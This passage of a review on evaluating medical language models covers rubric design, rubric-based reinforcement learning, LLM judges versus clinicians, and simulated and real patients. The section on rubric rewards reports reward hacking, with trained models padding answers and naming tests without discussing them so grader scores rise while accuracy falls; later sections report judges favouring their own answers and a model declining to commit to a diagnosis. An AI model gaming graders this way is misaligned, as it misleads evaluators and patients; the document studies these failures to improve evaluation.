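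These percentages depend heavily on which model does the checking. When five models checked the criteria and only faults found by a majority counted, the figures fell to 11.3% for non-atomic criteria and 55.9% for misaligned or rigid ones. The models often disagreed about which criteria were faulty, and no physician reviewed their judgments. A language model can judge a criterion too strict when the criterion relies on something a clinician would know but the question doesn't state. The audit gives good reason to check the criteria, but it is weak evidence that more than half of them are wrong.

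Dixit and Hosseini tested the effect of combined criteria directly by splitting them. Suppose a rubric gives 3 points for naming at least one of three warning signs. An answer that names one sign gets all 3 points, but it gets only 1 if the researchers split the item into three 1-point criteria. If the original item requires all three signs, splitting it raises that answer's score from zero to partial credit.

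As expected, splitting the "at least one" items lowered scores in the affected conversations by 8 to 16 points, and splitting the "all of" items raised them by 19. Across the whole benchmark, the two effects partly cancelled out, and scores fell by 0.6 to 2.9 points. The ranking of the six models did not change. Splitting may not be an improvement, since a physician who asked for at least one warning sign may have thought that one was enough.

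### What rubrics do better

Even with these faults, a rubric is less crude than an overlap score. Farrow and colleagues cite a test called RubricRobustness, in which negating a sentence changed HealthBench scores strongly and adding irrelevant material changed them much less. BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore tend to do the reverse. A rubric can also give points for a clarifying question, which overlap scores tend to penalise.

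A rubric score is also easy to inspect. If a model loses eight points, a physician can look up the criterion, read the answer and decide whether the deduction was fair. Nobody can do this with a BERTScore of 0.91. Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a HealthBench criterion, but at least they are disagreeing about a specific statement. Agnoli and colleagues found that the grading model agreed with physicians slightly more closely than physicians agreed with each other.

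The results on combined criteria suggest that rubrics are more reliable for ranking models than for certifying a single answer. As with overlap scores, scattered scoring errors can average out over many conversations, but averaging doesn't help when the rubrics keep missing the same kind of problem. If preference tuning made a model more fluent, more complete and slightly less accurate about doses, its HealthBench score would probably rise.

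### When the rubric becomes the reward

Developers can also use rubric scores to train a model, for example as the reward in GRPO. This lets them apply GRPO to questions with no single correct answer.

*Baichuan-M2* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter medical model trained this way in a simulated clinic, where one part of the system plays patients and another writes rubrics for the conversations. Its developers reported that it outperformed every other open model on HealthBench at the time. Its successor, *Baichuan-M3* (2026), adds a second check that compares individual medical claims with outside sources, because the developers were concerned that a single reward model might encourage fluent but false statements.

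Gains on rubrics do not always carry over to other tests. The KMed team cites an experiment called ConRub-Med, in which rubric training raised Qwen3-32B's score on HealthBench Hard, a test of medical conversation, from 9.5 to 33.2. The same model's score on MedXpertQA, a set of difficult medical exam questions, fell from 22.4 to 17.6.

The KMed team avoided this loss by training separate copies of a model for conversations and for exam-style tasks, then training one model to learn from them all. For the version that reasons before answering, the HealthBench Hard score rose from 23.8 to 51.5, and none of four exam scores fell by more than 0.2 points.

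The team also tested how the scoring method affects training. In one run, the grader judged every criterion separately and the reward was a weighted total. In the other, the grader read the whole rubric and gave the answer one overall rating. The table gives scores after 200 training steps.

| | Criteria judged separately | One overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard, unadjusted | 56.2 | 50.5 |
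| HealthBench Hard, adjusted for length | 3.8 | 31.9 |
| HealthBench Professional, unadjusted | 68.3 | 64.1 |
| HealthBench Professional, adjusted for length | 44.6 | 53.5 |

The model trained on separate criteria scored higher than the one trained on an overall rating before scores were adjusted for length, but lower afterward. Its answers grew to about twice the length of the other model's because each further criterion it met earned more reward, whereas an overall rating may stop rising once an answer is good enough. The adjusted score of 3.8 probably exaggerates the harm, because OpenAI designed the adjustment for clinicians' questions in HealthBench Professional, and the KMed team also applied it to HealthBench Hard. Still, the model has not clearly improved if adjusting for length lowers its score from 56 to 3.8.

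*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a similar experiment with Qwen3-4B. After training with a weighted total, the model's score on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate group of HealthBench's physician-consensus criteria, which the researchers had held out to test whether answers made the right decision for the user. When told only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Length was not the only cause of the drop, because shortening answers by 42% did not restore the lost score.

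The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases to find out what the reward encouraged. Naming a specific medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Removing the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A model can therefore gain more by mentioning extra tests and conditions than it loses by leaving out the most important recommendation.

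They then grouped related criteria so that an answer earned a group's points only if it met every criterion in the group, and added conditions that canceled those points, such as delaying urgent care. With this reward, the score on the conversation-specific criteria rose to 35.0. The score on the physicians' consensus criteria was 36.8, nearly 11 points higher than with the weighted total but still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

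Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished two ways rubric training can go wrong. The first is that the grader gives credit for criteria an answer doesn't meet. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and used three stronger models to check the grader's decisions. Early in training, all three rejected 39% of the criteria for which the trained model had newly gained credit. By the end, all three rejected 65%. Often the answer had only met part of a criterion or mentioned its topic. The trained model's score on HealthBench peaked partway through training and then fell, which exposed the problem.

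The second way is harder to detect. With a stronger grader, the trained model actually met more criteria, and three judges using the rubrics preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions. Without a rubric, the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the points in the training rubrics were for including something, and fewer than 9% were for being correct or avoiding a fault.

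No physicians judged these answers, so the size of the decline in quality is uncertain. But the model's HealthBench score kept rising until the end of training. By Mahmoud and colleagues' count, HealthBench gives about 76% of its weight to content that an answer should include. A developer who trains a model on one set of rubrics and tests it on another could see scores rise steadily while the answers become longer and less accurate.

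## Language models as judges of medical answers

Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, but a language model usually decides whether an answer meets them, mainly because physicians' time is expensive. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench consultations for Japan and had physicians and models grade the same answers. At list prices, the cheapest commercial model tested could give all 997 verdicts in the comparison for less than a dollar. Two physicians each had 15 minutes per case to review the criteria and grade, or about 40 hours in total over 80 cases.

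### What the judge is asked and shown

The simplest method is to give a model judge a question and an answer and have it return a single score for overall quality. This leaves the model to determine what a good answer needs and how much each fault matters.

Grading one criterion at a time leaves less to the judge's discretion. Under HealthBench's grading instructions, which Hisada and colleagues translated into Japanese, the judge receives the conversation, the answer, and a single criterion with its points. It returns a short explanation and "true" or "false". If a criterion contains several requirements, the answer must meet them all, but examples introduced by "such as" are optional. Negative criteria are easy to grade backwards, so the instructions include worked examples, such as a good answer that should get "false" for "Is overly verbose".

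A judge can also choose between two answers, which gives a win rate, or rate each one separately so that researchers can infer its preference. *DischargeSim* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used DeepSeek-V3 to rate simulated conversations in which another model explains to a patient leaving hospital what to do next. The study then compared the ratings with two clinicians' choices between pairs of outputs.

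Some judges are also given a reference answer. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), five models each filled a gap in 3,800 German sentences from medical students' flashcards. Nine models then judged the answers, with the flashcard's own answer as guidance. When that answer was "vitamin K", BLEU would give both "phylloquinone" and "fat-soluble vitamins" zero, but the judges were instructed to accept the first, because it is the chemical name, and reject the second as too general.

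Omissions from the judge's instructions can matter just as much. *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.2 judged the doctor's last reply in an Arabic consultation. A reply counted as correct if it went in the clinical direction physicians had set as the goal, and the instructions told the judge not to penalise mixing Arabic and English. After fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions, the share of correct replies from Mistral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter general model, rose from 44% to 68%, while its BERTScore fell from 58.4 to 56.0. The researchers read some of the fine-tuned replies and found them short and often in mixed language. The facts were good, but the replies probably communicated poorly. A rise in this judge's score is therefore weak evidence that a patient could follow the reply.

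### Panels of judges

Researchers sometimes use several models and take the majority verdict. This helps if the models make different mistakes. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time. The majority is right 89.6% of the time if their errors are unrelated, but still only 80% if they all make the same errors.

Philipp and colleagues tried all 57 possible panels of three, five or seven models drawn from their seven better judges. The best panel had a kappa of 0.695 with the physicians' consensus, compared with 0.694 for the best single judge. Even that difference is probably inflated, because the researchers picked the panel on the same 200 questions they used to measure it. All five models in the panel came from Google or OpenAI, so they may well have shared many of their errors.

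### Agreement with clinicians

We cannot expect a judge to agree with clinicians much more often than clinicians agree with each other, so the table gives both figures. Balanced F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for "met" verdicts and one for "not met". If half of the criteria are met, a judge that marks all of them as met scores 0.33.

The first row comes from *LiveMedBench*, for which Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) collected 2,756 cases from online medical communities and used a language model to turn the physicians' replies into criteria.

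| Study | What was compared | Judge and clinicians | Clinicians among themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Verdicts on single criteria (balanced F1) | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Yao and colleagues | Preferences between two outputs (kappa) | 0.591 | 0.715 |
| Philipp and colleagues | Verdicts on very short answers (kappa) | 0.694 for the best of nine judges | 0.709 |
| Hisada and colleagues | Verdicts on single criteria (balanced F1) | 0.795 to 0.851 for nine judges | 0.756 |

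The two figures in the last row are not comparable, although the models seem to beat the physicians. Hisada and colleagues compared two physicians' first verdicts with each other, but compared the models with the final verdicts, after a group including physicians had settled the disagreements. Settling disagreements removes some individual mistakes, so the final verdicts are easier to match.

The two physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898 against the final verdicts, and every model scored lower. This comparison favors the physicians because their own verdicts went into the final set. A fairer comparison uses 52 of the same cases for which the original HealthBench physicians' separate verdicts are public. Models grading in English scored 0.667 to 0.674 against those physicians, who scored 0.728 against each other.

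Hisada and colleagues note that their main result is consistent with earlier work, citing *ClinConsensus* and MedHELM, a broad set of medical tests by Bedi and colleagues that uses a jury of models. When a study reports that models agree with physicians better than physicians do, it is worth checking whether the models and physicians were measured against the same thing.

Philipp and colleagues tested physicians and judges in nearly the same way. They compared each of ten physicians with the majority of the other nine, which gave an average kappa of 0.709, and compared the judges with the majority of all ten. Gemini 3 Flash, the best judge, was only slightly behind the physicians. If the researchers had compared physicians in pairs, the average would have been 0.612, and the same judge would have appeared better than a physician.

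The result does not hold for every model or task. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller judge, had a kappa of only 0.327. The answers were each a single word or short term, and the judges had a reference to compare them with. A 200-word reply to a worried patient gives a judge many more chances to miss something.

The difference in agreement rates in *DischargeSim* could be due to chance, because it amounts to three of 49 cases. The two clinicians, a nurse and a physician, agreed with each other on 42 cases (85.7%), and the judge agreed with them on 39 (79.6%).

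The study also shows that one rating can't substitute for another. The judge rated GPT-4o above Llama 3.1-70B for language and delivery (3.98 against 3.69) but below it for content coverage (4.03 against 4.64). When the simulated patients took a multiple-choice test on their discharge instructions, those who had talked to GPT-4o got 71.9% of the questions right, against 84.3% for those who had talked to Llama. A language model played the patients, so the test measures how much information the conversation conveyed, not how well a tired person would remember it.

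### One overall score or many small verdicts

Yan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the same 50 cases in two ways. When it checked each rubric criterion separately, its scores had a correlation of 0.54 with two physicians' scores. When it gave one overall quality score, the correlation was 0.26 and not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The model and cases were the same, so the difference comes from how the researchers asked it to grade.

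The comparison probably gives the rubric grader an advantage, because the physicians graded the answers against the same criteria and their whole-case scores appear to come from those verdicts. Physicians giving an overall impression might have agreed more with the judge that gave an overall score. With only 50 cases, the 95% confidence intervals are also wide: about 0.31 to 0.71 for the rubric grader and −0.02 to 0.50 for the overall score.

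The overall scores were skewed towards the top of the scale, and the judge gave credit to answers that missed a contraindication, for which the rubric grader correctly gave zero. Without a criterion that requires it to check for the contraindication, a judge asked about general quality can give a fluent answer a high score, much as a human reader can.

### High agreement on whole models

In the English-Arabic study, the language-model judge's scores had a correlation of 0.978 with human scores, compared with 0.802 for BERTScore. These correlations use each of the 18 models' average score, not its scores on individual answers. The models answered 100 short medical questions in Arabic, and two final-year medical students marked the answers as correct or incorrect.

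By the students' count, the models' accuracy ranged from 6.5% to 87.5%, and models that far apart are easy to rank. The judge sometimes got the order wrong among models of similar quality. The students marked 45.5% of Jais-2-8B's answers as correct and 40% of Llama3-Med42-70B's, but the judge scored Llama3-Med42-70B higher, 25% to 23%. Versions of one model before and after preference tuning can be just as close in quality.

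The judge was also far stricter than the students. It marked 62% of GPT-5.2's answers as correct, while the students marked 84% as correct, so the judge and the students must have disagreed on at least 22 of the 100 answers on average. Correlation does not measure this gap, because subtracting 22 points from every model's score would leave the correlation unchanged.

Some of the strictness may come from the reference answers. Both students flagged about 6% of the questions as having a wrong reference answer, and a judge told to compare answers with the reference would tend to reject correct answers to those questions. Hisada and colleagues also found that judges differed in strictness. On a 100-point scale, GPT-6.1-Sol scored cases about 22 points below the physicians' final verdicts on average, while Qwen3.8-27B scored them about 5 points below. If a developer used one of these judges before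 preference tuning and the other afterwards, the score could change by about 17 points even if the answers stayed the same.

### Criteria and care in another country

A judge can apply a criterion correctly and still misgrade an answer if the criterion is wrong for the patient. One of Hisada and colleagues' cases, originally written in Brazilian Portuguese, involves a person with acute chest pain. They graded the same Japanese answers with a plain translation of the rubric and with a version that physicians had adapted to Japan. Claude Opus 5.5 told the user to call 119, Japan's ambulance number, and not to drive. It scored 0.51 with the translated rubric, which required Brazilian emergency numbers, and 0.84 with the adapted one. Eighteen models gave three answers each, and none of the 54 answers met the translated criterion about calling for help, while 48 met the adapted one.

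In cases where the conversation stayed the same, 17.7% of verdicts changed when a criterion's wording changed. Some of that is noise, since 7.3% of verdicts changed when the judge regraded an identical criterion. The ranking of the 18 models changed little (Kendall's τ = 0.817), so it was hard to tell from the leaderboard that the translated rubric was wrong about Japanese care.

The physicians also found criteria that were faulty from the start. One deducted 8 points for telling a user to stay on the line and follow the emergency dispatcher's instructions. A judge that applies this criterion as written will penalize every answer that gives that advice.

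Model judges that agree well with one country's physicians may be less reliable elsewhere. *Human Evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* compares five model judges with six clinicians on human and AI answers to real questions from Rwandan community health workers, and describes the reliability of such judges in global health as untested. A judge that agrees with German or Japanese physicians on their own countries' medicine may lack information about what a health worker in rural Rwanda can prescribe or where the nearest hospital is.

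### Order, length and family

A model judge's choice between two answers may depend on which comes first, especially if they are close in quality. Suppose two versions of a model are equally good. In 70 of 100 pairs, the judge picks the same answer in either order, and these verdicts are split evenly between the two versions. In the other 30, it picks whichever answer comes first. If the tuned version always comes first, its win rate is 65%. Randomising the order would bring the expected win rate back to 50%. Judging every pair in both orders would also expose the bias, because 30 verdicts would flip, and researchers can count those pairs as ties.

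Judges may also score long answers higher. A longer answer contains more that can earn credit, and many judges were trained on the choices of people who liked detail. Yan and colleagues attribute their overall-score judge's generous scores partly to length, though the correlation alone can't show how much length contributes. A direct test is to lengthen some answers without adding medical content, such as by restating the advice, and see whether their scores rise.

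Philipp and colleagues tested for favouritism towards a judge's own answers. Five of their nine judges had also answered the questions. For each of those judges, they calculated

self-preference = average of (judge's verdict − average verdict of judges from other families)

over the judge's own answers, with 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. Four of the five judges rated themselves more favourably than the outsiders did, by 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points. The exception, Qwen3-4B, was 4.4 points harsher on itself. Judges also tended to favour other models from their own family. Five of six such comparisons were positive, by 4.0 to 11.5 points, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was 6.2 points harsher than outsiders on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

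Differences of this size could change a ranking. By the physicians' count, the two best models in the study were 9.4 points apart.

The calculation does not fully separate favouritism from leniency, because a judge that marks every model leniently will also mark itself leniently. Researchers could separate the two by subtracting the judge's average leniency towards unrelated models. Writing style cannot explain much of the effect here, since the answers were only a word or short term. It is more likely that a model that gets an exam question wrong will often accept the same wrong answer as correct when it is the judge. In longer answers, a familiar style could add to the effect.

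The English-Arabic study used GPT-5.2 as both a judge and one of the models being judged. To check for self-preference, it confirmed that GPT-5.2 ranked similarly whether the students or GPT-5.2 itself did the judging. The published scores allow a more precise check. GPT-5.2 scored itself 22 points lower than the students did, Gemini 2.5 Flash 24 points lower and Claude Opus 4.6 23.5 points lower. If it favoured itself, it did so by no more than about two answers in a hundred.

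### When the judge helped to make the preference pairs

Much of a judge's bias should cancel out when researchers compare two versions of the same model, because strict scoring or a bias towards the judge's own model family applies to both versions. Preference tuning can make the bias unequal by making one version's answers more like those the judge is biased towards.

Suppose physicians would approve of 60% of the answers from both the SFT version and the DPO version of a model, and an unrelated judge model approves of 55% of each. A third judge is the model that chose the preferred answers in the DPO training pairs. It approves of 62% of the SFT answers and 72% of the DPO answers, because DPO trained the second version to write answers like the ones this judge chose. The ten-point gain shows that the training worked, but the answers are no better for patients.

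The judge may have labelled the preference pairs, as GPT-4 did for Dou and colleagues, or written the preferred answers, as GPT-4 did for the summaries it later graded in the study by Savage and colleagues. It may also come from the same family as the model that labelled the pairs or wrote the answers. In each case, some of the gain may be real, but the judge's scores can't show how much.

Company names are an imperfect guide to which models are related. When the judge and the model being judged came from the same developer, Hisada and colleagues sensibly also reported the model's rank under a second judge. Their main judge was a Qwen model, and they treated the Swallow models as coming from a different developer. But Swallow models are Qwen models with further training on Japanese, so their answers may reflect some of the same assumptions as the judge's. A model trained on answers from another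 company's model can also pick up that model's tendencies.

### Checks on a related judge

The most useful precaution is to choose a judge unrelated to the model being tested, to whoever labelled the pairs and to the source of the preferred answers. Researchers should choose the judge before they see the results. Hisada and colleagues fixed their selection rule in advance and tested the candidates against physicians' verdicts. The best was a 27-billion-parameter model that they could run themselves, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. It scored 0.851, compared with 0.825 when it used a medium amount of reasoning. A developer therefore does not always need the newest or largest model as a judge.

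Changing the judge is not enough if the new one receives the same narrow instructions. In the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, three judges preferred the trained model's answers when they used the rubrics and the original model's answers without them. Running the comparison with and without the rubrics takes little extra work, and if the results differ, training may have improved only what the rubric lists.

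Physicians can then grade a sample of answers from both versions without knowing which is which. The important figure is the difference between two gains:

excess gain = gain according to the judge − gain according to physicians

In the example above, the excess is ten points for the related judge and zero for the unrelated one. Checking the judge only on the SFT version would miss this bias, because it appears only after preference tuning. Agreement figures from other studies would miss it too, because they come from other models' answers. A judge with a kappa of 0.69 on German flashcards could still be badly wrong about a model that has learned to produce answers the judge scores highly.

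Researchers can also test a judge by planting errors, such as a changed dose or a missing warning, in answers from both the SFT and DPO versions of a model. A reliable judge should lower its score for both. If it lowers its score for the SFT answers but not for the smoother DPO answers, it is missing errors because of the DPO style.

Model judges would be more useful if they flagged the cases they could not decide, but they rarely do. Philipp and colleagues let both physicians and models abstain when they lacked the expertise to judge an answer. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two judges closest to the physicians, never abstained.

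Evaluators can instead use disagreement between two unrelated judge models to choose which answers physicians review. The two judges Hisada and colleagues chose gave the same verdict 86% of the time, so physicians would need to settle about one verdict in seven. They would also need to read some of the answers on which the judges agree, because two models can make the same mistake.

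## Testing whole consultations with simulated and real patients

Evaluators need whole conversations to find some failures, because a grader who reads one reply can tell whether its question is sensible, but not what the model would do with the patient's answer. The model may ask where a patient's stomach hurts but miss that the answer points to appendicitis, or it may identify possible appendicitis but explain it so vaguely that the patient stays at home.

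Medical schools test students on whole consultations using standardised patients, people who learn a case and play it the same way for every candidate. Most such tests of chat models use a language model to play the patient instead.

### Scripted patients for a preference-tuned model

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a test of this kind in *Integrating Physician Diagnostic Logic into Large Language Models*. Their method is closely related to the one in which the same group used flowchart labels to teach a model to ask more questions. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Baichuan2, with SFT on medical dialogues and then with DPO on 2,000 preference pairs. The pairs came from six rules about how a consultation should proceed, such as gathering information before giving a diagnosis. The rules reward naming a disease whether or not it is correct, so diagnostic accuracy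 is a fairly independent test of the trained models.

The test has 72 cases from a Chinese textbook on standardised patients. Each consultation works as follows:

1. The researchers load the patient's record and a script, with an average of 37 questions and answers, into a searchable database.
2. The model under test plays the doctor. After each of its messages, the software retrieves the four most relevant passages, and GPT-4 uses them to write the patient's reply in one or two sentences.
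3. The simulated patient volunteers nothing. If the doctor recommends a test, the patient reports the result. If the doctor asks no question, the patient asks what the disease is and how to treat it.
4. The conversation stops after five rounds at most.
5. Two doctors independently compare the transcript with a checklist of key symptoms, tests and diseases.

Each category has its own score:

score = average, over all patients, of (items passed / items on the checklist)

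A model gets credit for a symptom only if it asks the patient about that symptom. It fails the diagnosis if it names four or more possible diseases at once, so it cannot score by listing every possibility.

Dou and colleagues also calculated overlap scores for the same models on MedDG, a collection of Chinese online consultations in which the doctors' replies are very short.

| | Qwen, SFT | Qwen, SFT and DPO | Baichuan2, SFT | Baichuan2, SFT and DPO |
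|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key symptoms asked about | 15.9% | 25.9% | 10.8% | 24.1% |
| Key tests requested | 30.1% | 44.1% | 26.3% | 41.1% |
| Diagnoses correct | 33.8% | 54.4% | 39.1% | 56.7% |
| BLEU-4 on MedDG | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| ROUGE-L F1 on MedDG | 17.4 | 10.3 | 14.4 | 13.1 |
| Average reply length on MedDG | 50 | 149 | 64 | 100 |

A developer who chose between the two Qwen versions by BLEU would have kept the one that made far fewer correct diagnoses. Qwen's ROUGE-L recall rose from 26.4 to 36.9 after DPO, so its replies covered more of the doctors' wording. But they were three times as long, and precision fell from 19.5 to 7.5. Across MedDG and two other collections, BLEU-4 fell in five of six comparisons and stayed the same in the sixth. The overlap scores and the diagnoses come from the same models but different conversations.

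The paper reports Baichuan2's gain in diagnosis as 17.6%, by which it means percentage points; the relative increase is 45%. The size of the gain is uncertain because there were only 72 cases. If each case were scored right or wrong and the two versions' results were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2 to 34 points. Qwen's gain of 20.6 points makes it less likely that the improvement is due to chance.

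Some of the gain may come from the simulated patient supplying test results at once. A real patient typing at home seldom has results such as an ultrasound report ready. In one variant, Dou and colleagues gave every rule equal weight and ignored later turns when they labelled the preference pairs. The resulting Baichuan2 model asked about only 5.1% of key symptoms, fewer than before DPO, but it requested 40.7% of the key tests, and its diagnostic accuracy was slightly higher than before, at 43.7%.

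The tuned models may also have been more willing to commit to a diagnosis. When a patient had appendicitis, Baichuan2's general chat version listed three possible diseases and later declined to choose, saying it was a language model. The rules discourage such refusals. Committing to a diagnosis is useful when it is right, but the checklist deducts nothing for a wrong one, so a confident mistake scores no worse than a refusal.

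The work is early, and its authors considered the models too inaccurate for practical use. Researchers have since built simulated patients from hospital records and tested chat systems with real people.

### Making simulated patients more faithful

*MentalHospital* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simulates psychiatric patients from 1,193 anonymised records covering 76 disorders. The model under test interviews the patient, requests examinations, writes a clinical note, ranks possible disorders and proposes treatment. It gets no result for an examination that is not in the record.

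The simplest way to simulate a patient is to give a language model the patient's record and tell it to play the part. Yang and colleagues tested two additions. The first bases how the patient speaks and behaves on the record's mental status examination, which describes features such as mood, speech and thinking. The second divides the patient's history into topics and has the patient recall only the one under discussion.

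| Simulated patient | Evidence covered | Hallucination rate | Realism (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 72.4% | 7.8% | 2.12 |
| With manner only | 72.4% | 9.0% | 4.12 |
| With memory by topic only | 84.8% | 4.5% | 3.55 |
| With both | 88.9% | 3.1% | 4.17 |

Adding a manner of speaking nearly doubled the realism rating, but the simulated patient also invented slightly more. A simulated patient can therefore seem convincing while giving the model false information, so researchers need to check what it says against the record as well as ask clinicians whether it seems real. In a survey, five psychiatrists, three psychologists and 14 medical trainees gave the whole environment an average rating of 3.88 out of 5.

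Psychiatrists and psychologists who took the test averaged 87.4% on five measures of agreement with the records. Medical trainees averaged 77.2% and GPT-5.5 averaged 51.5%. Some of the gap may reflect hospital routine, because the test treats the examinations in the record as the right ones. The human experts requested 92% of those examinations, while no model in the main results requested more than 25%.

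One case shows that a model can comfort a patient and still interview poorly. The patient reported anxiety and strange sounds. GPT-5.5 asked whether the sounds were like whispering in the ear or came from outside, while Qwen3-14B offered sympathy and asked the patient to say more. A specially trained model judge gave Qwen3-14B 4 out of 5 for empathy and GPT-5.5 1 out of 5. But GPT-5.5 uncovered 76% of the mental status findings, against 12% for Qwen3-14B. Training on preference pairs that reward only a soothing tone could push a model towards interviews like Qwen3-14B's.

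### Preferences over steps in a diagnosis

*DxDirector* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied DPO to individual steps of a diagnosis. Its 7-billion-parameter model starts with a vague complaint and selects at each step what to find out next. It answers medical knowledge questions itself and prompts a physician for anything that requires an examination or test.

To make the preference pairs, the researchers sampled three candidate steps at each point and let the model continue to a final diagnosis. Each candidate then received a reward:

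reward = 10 / number of requests to the physician, if the diagnosis is correct; otherwise 0

A correct diagnosis after two requests receives a reward of 5, and one after five requests receives 2. DPO trained the model to prefer the reasoning that led to the higher reward. The rule saves physicians' time, but a lucky guess after one request receives a higher reward than a careful diagnosis after four. Xu and colleagues added a separate monitoring model that hands high-risk cases to a physician, but the reward does not account for risk.

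Part of DxDirector's evaluation used the records of 160 inpatients at a leading Chinese hospital. Two GPT-4o agents replayed what the patients and specialists had done. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 then scored each model's diagnosis by how well it agreed with the specialists', and DxDirector came first in all nine departments. Three physicians reviewed a 10% sample and ranked the models in nearly the same order (Kendall's τ = 0.83).

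GPT-4o also judged whether each diagnosis could replace the specialist's. It approved 75% of DxDirector's diagnoses in cardiovascular medicine and 60% to 67% in five other departments, but no more than half in dermatology or general surgery. Each department had an average of 18 patients. The percentages measure agreement between written diagnoses, and no patient received treatment based on the model's answer.

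On ClinicalBench, a set of 1,500 real cases, DxDirector's accuracy was 63.5%, compared with 47.3% for DeepSeek-R1, a far larger general model. DxDirector made about three requests to the simulated physician per case, while most general models made four to eight. DxDirector had three stages of training, including DPO, that the general models did not, so the comparison cannot show how much DPO contributed. Replayed records are also limited to answers to questions that someone asked at the time.

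### Members of the public with a chat model

Real users may describe symptoms badly, ignore a question or misunderstand the answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant imagined having the symptoms in one or two of ten invented scenarios. They had to choose the right level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine or a trusted website.

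When given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversations with participants, the models mentioned one in 66% to 73% of cases, and participants then listed one in fewer than 34.5%. The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition and chose the right level of care about as often.

Information was lost in both directions between users and models. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out necessary details, and in nine of these the user never supplied them. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, so participants were hardly any better than the models at identifying the right ones. The models were also inconsistent. When two users described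 a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants. The simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real ones. Across the ten scenarios, their scores for naming conditions were unrelated to real users' scores, and their scores for choosing care were only weakly related. The simulated users also varied much less than real people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated users chose the right level of care or none did.

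These simulated users had only a scenario and a short prompt, so patients built like those in MentalHospital might behave more realistically. But Yang and colleagues compared their simulated patients with records and clinicians' opinions, which does not show that real patients would respond to a chat model the same way. The gains Dou and colleagues found with scripted patients could therefore shrink with real people, who might answer the model's extra questions less clearly than GPT-4 did.

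The chat models in this experiment date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants also only imagined their symptoms. Someone in real pain might read the advice more carefully, or be too frightened to describe the problem well.

### A supervised study in a clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE system with real patients at a primary care practice in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults completed a text conversation with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE took a history and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The researchers analysed the 98 patients who then attended their appointments.

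A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it because of distress or possible harm, or at the patient's request. Supervisors stepped in with a comment three times, once to rule out a possible emergency, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE about the date of an operation. They stopped none of the 100 conversations, which is still compatible with a true stop rate of up to about 3%. The patients were also at relatively low risk, because clinic staff had screened out emergencies and the researchers excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints.

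Eight weeks later, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's output used the patients' records to settle on a final diagnosis for each case. AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities included that diagnosis, or something very close, in 88 of 98 cases. It was first on the list in 55.

Other physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and management plans with those of the patients' own doctors without knowing the source. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective.

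The doctors' opinions were not independent of AMIE's, because the clinic sent them AMIE's transcript and list before the visit. Doctors who had been able to read this material completed 44 surveys, and in 57% of these they said that the conversation had probably or definitely changed what they did. For 52 patients, no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis, so AMIE's suggestions may have influenced the diagnosis against which the researchers scored AMIE.

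Every patient used AMIE, so the study cannot show whether appointments went better than they would have without it. It also does not test medical preference tuning, because AMIE was a general Gemini 2.5 model with detailed instructions and no medical fine-tuning. After 50 conversations, the researchers switched to a faster version of Gemini to reduce delays.

### Trials that measure care

A randomised trial can supply the missing comparison. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 2,069 patients to use a chatbot called PreA alone, with staff support, or not at all before seeing a specialist. PreA took a history, suggested diagnoses and tests, and wrote a report for the specialist.

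Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes for those who did not. Specialists' average rating for coordination of care was 3.69 with PreA alone and 1.73 without it, and patients' average rating for ease of communication was 3.99 with PreA alone and 3.44 without it. These are measures of how care was delivered, and a shorter consultation does not show that the patient received the right treatment. Specialists who had a report would also have known that the patient had used the chatbot, which could have affected their ratings.

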